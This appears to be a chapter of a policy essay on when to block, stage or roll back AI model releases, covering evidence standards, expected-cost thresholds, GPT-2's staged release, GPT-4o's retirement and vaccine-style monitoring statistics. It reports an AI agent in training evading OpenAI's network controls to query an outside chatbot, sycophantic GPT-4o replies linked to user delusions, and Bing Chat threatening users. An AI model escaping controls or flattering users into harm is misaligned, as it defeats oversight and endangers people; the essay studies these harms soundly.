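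According to a University of Cambridge summary, Orben and Matias describe a cycle that rewards companies for not investigating harm. Companies spend too little on safety research and leave it to independent scientists, who lack money and access to data. Good causal evidence therefore arrives late or never. Without it, governments struggle to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for research. Matias adds that some executives have allegedly refused to put substantial resources into safety without causal evidence, which they also decline to fund.

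The two researchers propose a system of "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, affected communities or members of the public would decide how much evidence of harm is enough to begin testing remedies. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety testing secret, the panel would require less evidence. Researchers would test remedies while still investigating the harm. For example, a company could test break reminders on heavy chatbot users before anyone knew how many of them were dependent.

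This proposal reduces the evidence needed to test a remedy, which is a much less drastic step than blocking a launch. Extending it to release decisions would be riskier, because a panel that blocked models on very little evidence could easily be swayed by the kind of panic Orben described five years earlier. But the penalty for secrecy would work well for both remedies and releases, because a company could avoid it by sharing its data.

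### When demands for evidence cause delay

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding strong evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to get. They think the existing evidence is skewed. Researchers can easily train a model to stop making openly prejudiced statements, for instance, but subtler bias is harder to measure and persists. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what caused it.

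A good record can be misleading too. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues write that this record was part of the reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Nine successes are very little evidence of safety, because even if each flight had a 28% chance of disaster, nine flights in a row would succeed about 5% of the time.

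Industries have used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. A doctor testifying to the US Congress about tobacco in 1965 opposed any action without "reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped the company delay action, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

Green's "always" goes too far. Tobacco was deadly, so in hindsight every call for more research looks like an excuse. The comic-book case gives less support for acting early. In the 1950s, American politicians restricted comic books in the hope of reducing aggression among adolescents, but Orben notes that adolescent aggression remained a major problem. Someone who knows only one of these cases will want to act early if it is tobacco and wait if it is comic books, but a developer with a new chatbot doesn't know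 which case its own will resemble.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They do not recommend banning products on weak evidence, and they accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But they argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because requirements to assess risks, monitor a released model and report incidents produce the missing evidence. Blocking a release over its effects on users would be substantive regulation, so their argument supports a required assessment much more strongly than a ban.

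Casper and colleagues disagree with their opponents less than the argument suggests. They criticise a 2024 article, led by Rishi Bommasani, that called for a "high evidentiary standard" before any highly committal policy. But in the California report a year later, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence should include modelling, simulations and historical comparisons as well as harms that have already happened. They also recommended policies that generate more evidence, as Casper and colleagues do.

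### How sure is sure enough?

People can agree about the evidence and still disagree about what to do. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who argues that social media harms teenagers, describes such a dispute in *Why Some Researchers Think I’m Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness*. Four of his critics said that the evidence was too weak to support his claim, not that social media was harmless. Haidt and his critics disagree partly about the standard of proof, which is how sure someone has to be before accepting a claim or acting on it.

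A simple calculation gives a standard of proof for blocking a release. Let p be the probability that the model is harmful. Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless model, such as lost sales and the help that users go without. Let H be the cost of releasing a harmful one. If the developer blocks the model, the expected cost is the chance that it was harmless multiplied by B:

(1 − p) × B

If the developer releases it, the expected cost is p × H. Blocking is the cheaper choice when:

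p × H > (1 − p) × B, which gives p > B ÷ (B + H)

The table shows the cut-off for different costs. The units don't matter as long as B and H use the same ones.

| Cost of blocking a harmless model (B) | Cost of releasing a harmful model (H) | Block if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1 | 99 | 1% |
| 19 | 1 | 95% |

Someone who won't block a model until they are 95% sure that it is harmful is acting as if a needless block were 19 times worse than a harmful release. That could be reasonable for a model that might slightly annoy its users, but not for one that might drive some of them to suicide. (A statistically significant result at the usual 5% level doesn't mean that the harm is 95% likely.)

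The strong precautionary principle makes the opposite mistake by leaving out B, so the cut-off falls to zero and any suspicion of harm, however slight, is enough to block a model. B should include any harm the old model continues to do while the new one is held back, which is how the calculation accounts for Sunstein's point about the risks of inaction.

The calculation also shows why the quality of a study matters. If H is nine times B, the cut-off is 10%. In the earlier example, a model had a 5% chance of being harmful if it passed the strong study and a 19% chance if it passed the weak one. The developer could truthfully announce in either case that a study had found no evidence of harm, but should release the model only if it passed the strong study.

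Less drastic actions need less evidence. Suppose releasing a harmful model would do 99 units of harm, cancelling a harmless one would do 50, and delaying a harmless one by a week would do 1. The developer should cancel the model only if it is more than about 34% likely to be harmful. But a delay is justified if that likelihood is above 1%, provided a week is long enough to discover the problem. By this reasoning, the uneasy testers of GPT-4o in April 2025 had a good case for waiting, even though a vague feeling that something was off would not have justified scrapping the update.

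In practice nobody knows p exactly. If reasonable estimates run from 2% to 30% and the cut-off is 10%, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. If the developer has it, the developer must show that p is below 10% before launching, whereas if critics have it, the launch goes ahead unless they can show that p is above 10%. The developer has the model, the users and the data, so it can usually narrow the range much more easily than critics can. That is a strong reason to give it the burden when the possible harm is severe.

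### Why the cut-off is partly a value judgement

No experiment can show how many cases of severe dependence are as bad as withholding a useful tool from a million people. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued more generally in a 1953 paper, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when it is strong enough for them to accept the hypothesis. He argued that this decision should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

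Heather Douglas, another philosopher, argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that researchers make value judgments even if they report only p and leave B and H to someone else. Her examples included studies of the chemical dioxin, in which experts examining the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, while leaving them out makes researchers more likely to miss a real danger. They have to choose between those errors before they have any p to report.

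Studies of chatbots also involve a choice about how to count doubtful cases. In Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, the automated marker and the human raters often disagreed about difficult replies. A team that counts every doubtful reply as manipulative will rate the same model as more dangerous than a team that counts only the clear ones, though neither has made a factual error. Teams can make this choice visible by publishing both totals.

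None of this makes the cut-off arbitrary. People who disagree about H can still agree that a 40% chance of a severe harm is too high, and they can check whether a developer has used the same values for a profitable model as for an unprofitable one. But the cut-off does depend on whose losses the developer counts. Suppose a company would lose 1 by blocking a harmless model, and society would lose 9 if the company released a harmful one, with the company bearing only 1 of the 9. If the company counted only its own losses, its cut-off would be 50%, so it would release a model with a 40% chance of being harmful. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would block any model with more than a 10% chance.

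## Can staged release and rollback replace a threshold?

A developer that can't tell whether a model is too risky can release it to a small group, watch what happens, and then widen access, hold it steady or withdraw the model. In the B ÷ (B + H) rule, limiting exposure lowers H, the harm from releasing a harmful model, so a small first stage can be reasonable even when a full launch would not be. But someone still has to decide what would end the stage.

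### The slow release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. The company had built the model in four sizes, measured in parameters, which are the numbers a model learns during training. It published the smallest first and the others over nine months, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe:

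- February: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million parameters, with sample text from all four sizes to help researchers build detectors
- August: 774 million parameters
- November: 1.5 billion parameters

Between stages, OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI found no large-scale misuse. It acknowledged that governments and skilled criminal groups are much harder to observe, so the lack of visible misuse by them was weak evidence that they weren't misusing the model.

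Four universities and institutes also studied the model. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed fake news articles that GPT-2 had written. Readers found hand-picked articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. A follow-up study without hand-picking found that credibility differed less between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million versions, which suggested that the final stage would add less risk of this kind than the previous stage.

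GPT-2's text became harder to detect as the model grew. A simple program could tell it from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest version but only 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Anyone who had studied only the smallest version would have overestimated how well the program could detect text from the largest. OpenAI's better detector later reached about 95% on the largest version.

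Much of this evidence came from OpenAI's partners rather than from watching the public use the small models. The partners had early access to the larger models, under legal agreements or through a secure interface. A test with selected partners can therefore be more informative than a public stage, if the developer chooses the partners well. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access if they published unflattering results.

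Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger of GPT-2. Others thought holding back large models made it harder to defend against them. Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar model called GROVER, argued for releasing such models because they were good at detecting fake text. The delay had a limited effect because students at Brown University published a similar model. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since motivated people could replicate GPT-2.

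A more basic weakness was that OpenAI had no stopping rule. It wrote that examples of real misuse would affect the timing of its releases, but did not specify how much misuse, or what kind, would stop the next one. It also couldn't have reversed any stage. If a spam campaign had appeared in June, OpenAI could have withheld the larger versions but not recalled the smaller ones people had already downloaded.

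### Which releases can a developer correct?

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access. A fully closed model stays inside the company, while a gradual or staged release widens access over a set period. With hosted access, people use the model through a website or app. API access lets programmers build the model into their own products. People can run a downloadable model on their own machines, and a fully open release also includes components such as the training data.

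Developers can monitor, limit or end access to hosted and API models, but not to copies that people have downloaded. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes five kinds of restriction that a developer can impose after launch on a model it still controls. The paper is about catastrophic risks, so the table's examples for dependence are illustrations.

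| Correction | Example from *Deployment Corrections* | Possible use against dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block people who misuse the model | Keep a new model from users who recently showed signs of a crisis |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour | Cap daily time in companion chats |
| Restrict capabilities or features | Filter outputs or reset long sessions | Turn off a voice that users find hard to leave |
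| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications | Ban companion apps built on the model |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market | Return everyone to an older model |

Corrections milder than withdrawing the model are useful when the evidence is moderate. For example, a company that suspects long sessions harm users could reset sessions after an hour and see whether users improve.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers prepare for all this before launch by setting the triggers, deciding who has authority to act, arranging a fallback for customers who rely on the model, and reserving the right in contracts to restrict it. Some triggers could work automatically, which helps when a failure spreads quickly, while others need human judgement. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) also lists thresholds and continuous monitoring among the things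 that corrections depend on. Both works therefore treat thresholds as part of a staged release. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear how to assess deployed models for less acute risks, and dependence is usually a less acute risk.

### OpenAI's three stages

In November 2026, OpenAI described safety reviews that treat research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, explains what happens at each stage.

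During research, OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated environments without internet access. Employees then use the model for real work, giving it access to the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. OpenAI studies how the model behaves during this work before deciding whether to release it publicly. After release, AI agents and human reviewers look for customers who try to copy the model or misuse it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They also look for misbehaviour by the model.

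Users who become dependent or distressed are not on that list. OpenAI may check for them separately, since it promised in May 2025 to treat problems with a model's personality as reasons to block a launch. But the internal stage is a poor test for these harms, because employees who use a model to write code are unlikely to respond like lonely teenagers who talk to it at night.

External deployment also takes a model from several thousand employees to as many as 1.2 billion users. OpenAI sometimes widens public access gradually, as it did with Astra. A company that wanted evidence about wellbeing would have to divide the public release into stages large enough to detect harm and small enough to limit it.

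Switching a model off takes less time than deciding to do so. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training got around the company's network controls and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the work. When the problem is a gradual rise in user distress instead of a security breach, the decision could easily take weeks.

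### How large should a stage be?

Suppose a company has 1.2 billion users and gives a new model to a random 1% of them, or 12 million people, for four weeks. Another 12 million randomly chosen users keep the old model. If one in 100,000 users of the old model has a psychiatric emergency during those weeks, that group will have about 120 cases.

To judge whether the new model is worse, the company can divide the difference between the groups by the amount that chance would typically produce. For rare events, that amount is about the square root of the total number of cases:

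z = (cases with the new model − cases with the old model) ÷ √(all cases)

If the new model doubles the risk, its group will have about 240 cases, and z is 120 ÷ √360, or about 6.3. Chance alone would almost never produce a difference that large. If the model raises the risk by only 20%, its group will have about 144 cases, and z is 24 ÷ √264, or about 1.5. The usual cutoff for statistical significance is 1.96, so the company would detect the smaller rise only about one time in three.

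The table shows how this changes with the size of the stage. Each row assumes a comparison group of the same size.

| Users given the new model | Cases expected with the old model | z if the risk doubles | z if it rises by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (1.2 million) | 12 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1% (12 million) | 120 | 6.3 | 1.5 |
| 5% (60 million) | 600 | 14.1 | 3.3 |

A sensible plan would therefore use the 1% stage to look for a doubling of the risk and the 5% stage to look for a smaller rise. If the new model doubled the risk, the 1% stage would cause about 120 extra emergencies, compared with 12,000 if the company launched it to everyone for the same four weeks. If the model raised the risk by 20%, the 5% stage would cause about 120 extra emergencies, compared with 2,400 after a full launch.

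A staged release also supplies the missing base rate, because the group with the old model shows how many emergencies to expect among the company's own users. However, the company has to find the cases, and if someone in hospital stops using the chatbot, it would see only an inactive account.

### Checking every week without raising false alarms

The company shouldn't wait four weeks to look at the results, because more people might be harmed in the meantime. But repeated checks raise the risk of a false alarm. With a z-score threshold of 1.96, checking four times as the data accumulate raises that risk from 5% to about 13%.

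In 1977, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed a simple correction, a higher bar at every check. The table gives the bar that keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5%.

| Number of evenly spaced checks | Chance of a false alarm with a bar of 1.96 | Bar that keeps it at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.96 |
| 4 | 13% | 2.36 |
| 10 | 19% | 2.56 |
| 20 | 25% | 2.67 |

The higher bar makes a real rise harder to detect, so with four checks the company needs up to a fifth more users to keep the same power. In return, it can stop much earlier when the harm is large. In the example, a model that doubled the risk would produce about 60 cases in the first week, compared with 30 with the old model. That gives a z of about 3.2, which is above the bar of 2.36.

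Vaccine monitoring uses the same principle. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, a partnership between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several healthcare organisations, can check medical records every week after a new vaccine comes into use. One of its methods compares how well the data fit a raised risk with how well they fit no change. If analysts expect μ cases and see a larger number, c, the score is:

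c × ln(c ÷ μ) − (c − μ)

The analysts decide in advance how long to monitor and set a limit for the score that gives the whole series of checks a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a period in which they expect 120 cases, the limit is about 4. If they expected 30 cases by the end of the first week and saw 60, the score would be 11.6, which is over the limit and would raise an alarm. If they expected 120 by the end of the period and saw 144, the score would be 2.3, and there would be no alarm.

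This kind of monitoring has changed medical advice. It showed that toddlers who received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had about one more fever-related seizure per 2,300 doses than those who received the chickenpox vaccine separately. In 2008, the committee that advises the US government on vaccines stopped preferring the combined version. No ban was needed, because a slightly safer alternative already existed. An AI company with an older model will often have such an alternative too.

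A chatbot company could write a similar rule before a stage begins. With invented figures, it might be:

*For four weeks, a random 1% of adult users will have the new model, and another random 1% will keep the old one. Every Monday, clinicians who don't know which model each person used will count the psychiatric emergencies so far. If the new model's group has more and z is above 2.36, the head of safety will return that group to the old model within 24 hours. If z never exceeds 2.36, the company may widen access to 5% of users for another four weeks, but no further.*

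A 1% stage can easily miss a 20% rise, so getting through it without an alarm is a reason to run a larger stage, not to launch to everyone. The company would also want a faster trigger for individual cases. For example, if the model helped even one person plan a suicide, the company could pause the stage for a week without waiting for a statistical difference.

### What a rollback can't undo

A rollback protects future users, but it doesn't help people who have already been harmed. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it could restore the earlier version within a day, but it couldn't reverse the decision of anyone the update had encouraged to stop taking medication. If a model could cause deaths, releasing it to 1% of users first, even with perfect execution, means accepting that some people may die before the company detects the problem.

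A four-week stage, like a four-week trial, will also miss an illness that takes six months to develop, and the company will then widen access to a harmful model. The company could keep 1% of users on the old model for a year after everyone else had switched, so that it could still see a difference that appeared in month eight. But it would be running an outdated model for millions of people, and by month eight it would probably have replaced the new model several times, so it would be measuring the combined effect of the new model and its successors.

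A staged release can miss a model's effects on society entirely. If it starts with a random 1% of users, they will be scattered across thousands of workplaces, so no employer will reorganise its hiring around the model, and no news system will change. Launching in one country first would be a better test, but hiring data might still take a year to show an effect, and differences between countries would make the data hard to interpret.

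O'Brien and colleagues exclude open-source models from their proposals because nobody can recall open weights. A developer can still stage such a release by hosting the model for several months before publishing the weights. Hosting would reveal some harms to ordinary users, but not what people will do after they retrain the model or remove its safety features. The decision to publish the weights needs its own threshold, which should be stricter than the one for hosting the model.

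Withdrawing a model can also become harder as people get used to it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay, which had begun posting offensive messages, after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, which made up facts, after three days. In 2023, O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that neither had been available long enough for many people to rely on it, and worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw models that had become part of other products. OpenAI later had this problem with individual users.

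### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and it helped ChatGPT gain daily users. Many people liked the model because it seemed to understand them, often by mirroring and encouraging what they said. Doctors later linked it to delusions in some users. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* describes how OpenAI tried to withdraw the model.

In August 2025, after reports of psychotic episodes became public, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. So many users protested that the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, questions about the model dominated a public Q&A with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He said that some users loved it and that it was causing others harm they didn't want, and he promised to keep it available to paying adults.

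In late January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o for good on 13 February. It said that few people still used the model, but the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that the harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer models. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge combined 13 lawsuits against OpenAI that involved suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most involving GPT-4o.

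The lawsuits and the 300 cases don't provide a rate of harm, and some users said the model had helped them, including a 42-year-old man who told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide. OpenAI reported that only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose GPT-4o each day, but The Decoder notes that this could be hundreds of thousands of people. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that called for Altman to be retired instead of the model. A former family therapist who was close to her AI persona feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides.

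Users' dependence on GPT-4o therefore gave OpenAI reasons both to withdraw the model and to hesitate, because the people most attached to it may have been the ones it was harming, and they also had the most to lose from a sudden withdrawal. A developer that relies on rollback needs to act before such attachments form or withdraw the model gradually. OpenAI could have stopped offering GPT-4o to new users in August 2025, moved existing users to another model over several months, and checked on those who used it most. Doctors similarly taper some antidepressants because stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms.

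A written rule might also have changed the timing. In May 2024, OpenAI could have published a rule to stop offering the model to new users if, after six months, its users showed more signs of delusion than similar people on an older model. The company could then have acted while far fewer users were attached to the model, and the protests would have been easier to resist because the rule was already public. Instead, nine months after the April 2025 rollback, it was still deciding what to do about the version it had restored.

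### Rofecoxib and the limits of surveillance

Drug companies also release their products in stages. They usually test a new drug on a few dozen people, then hundreds, then thousands, before a regulator decides whether they can sell it. Once the drug is on sale, doctors and companies report side effects, and researchers study patients' records. Regulators accept that trials before sale will miss rare harms, so they rely on this surveillance to find them.

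The painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, shows how surveillance can fail even when a trial produces a warning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in May 1999. A trial of about 8,000 patients, published in November 2000, found that 0.4% of those on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, naproxen. Merck, the drug's maker, argued that naproxen might have protected people's hearts, which the trial could not rule out because it had no placebo group.

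Rofecoxib stayed on sale for almost four more years. In a later trial, Merck compared it with a placebo in 2,586 people to see whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Among those taking rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo. By the same calculation as before, z is 20 ÷ √72, or about 2.4. The trial's independent monitoring board recommended stopping the study, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide in September 2004. FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues later estimated that rofecoxib had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US.

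Some people had the authority to stop the placebo trial, but no rule stated what evidence would end the drug's sale to the public, so Merck and the FDA could keep discussing how to explain the 2000 result. A rule could have required Merck to finish a placebo trial by 2002 or suspend sales. This is a strong argument against using staged release instead of a threshold, because companies and regulators had staged the drug's release and were watching for side effects, but still took years to act on a warning.

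AI companies have some advantages over Merck. They can return users to an older model within a day, randomly assign millions of people to different models, and see some effects almost immediately. But a trial of 2,586 people could detect a near doubling in heart attacks and strokes because these are fairly common among older patients. Detecting a similar increase in a harm that affects one user in 100,000 would take millions of people. Drug companies also can't sell a new drug until a regulator approves it, whereas an AI company can usually decide for itself when to move to the next stage.

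### Is staging an experiment on users?

It sounds unethical to randomly give 12 million people a model that might make them ill and count how many become ill. In medical research, participants normally have to know about the risks and agree to take part. Technology companies usually rely on their terms of service instead. For a week in 2012, Facebook changed how many happy or sad posts almost 700,000 users saw, to find out whether this affected what they posted. Many people were angry when they learned about it in 2014, because nobody had asked the users.

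The best reply is that a full launch exposes everyone to the same risk without their consent, and the company learns less from it. If giving the new model to all 1.2 billion users at once would be acceptable, it is hard to see why giving it to 12 million would be worse. A staged release harms fewer people if the model turns out to be dangerous.

This reply depends on the company honestly believing the new model is about as safe as the old one, or safer. If its own testers think the model is dangerous, a full launch would be wrong, so comparing a staged release with a full launch doesn't justify the staged release. The company should fix the model or study it with volunteers. The reply is also weaker if the company uses the stage to see how much harm it can get away with. A written stopping rule helps here because it commits the company to ending the stage at a level of harm it has to defend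 in public.

Asking for consent would meet the objection more directly, but it would change who takes part. People who volunteer to try a new model may be more confident with technology and less isolated than other users, so the results could make the model look safer than it is. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone in the stage that they have a new model, let them switch back, and leave out children and people who have recently shown signs of a crisis. Before giving the model to those groups, the company would need a separate study with more supervision and explicit consent from participants or their parents.

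### When a stage needs a threshold of its own

Staged release can replace a threshold before launch only when harm grows roughly in proportion to the number of users. Dependence and distress mostly grow this way, so releasing a model to 1% of users limits them to about 1% of what a full launch would cause. Cyberattacks and biological weapons don't, because one person in the first stage could harm millions of others, and a 1% stage with 12 million users would almost certainly include some criminals. For these two risks, the developer still needs to set a capability threshold before anyone outside the company has access.

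Even for dependence, the developer needs some evidence before the first stage. A test with simulated users takes days and can show that a model encourages suicide, so there is no good reason to discover that with real people. The threshold for the first stage can be fairly loose for subtle harms, which simulated users can't reveal, and strict for replies that could kill someone.

The developer needs a rule for widening access between stages as well as one for stopping. Many results will be inconclusive, like the z of 1.5 in the example, and a company with a finished product will usually want to continue. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that OpenAI's managers overrode an internal team's warning about a sycophantic update because they prioritized engagement. Whoever applies the rules should therefore not be responsible for increasing use of the product. An outside body would be better,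 if it had access to the data and the power to hold the release at its current stage.

After the final stage, the developer needs a threshold for withdrawal and a plan for the people who will miss the model. OpenAI's governance framework for new AI laws already partly allows for this by letting risk assessment continue after deployment and draw on monitoring of released models. Monitoring can show that users are doing worse, but the company also has to decide in advance how large a decline would make it act.
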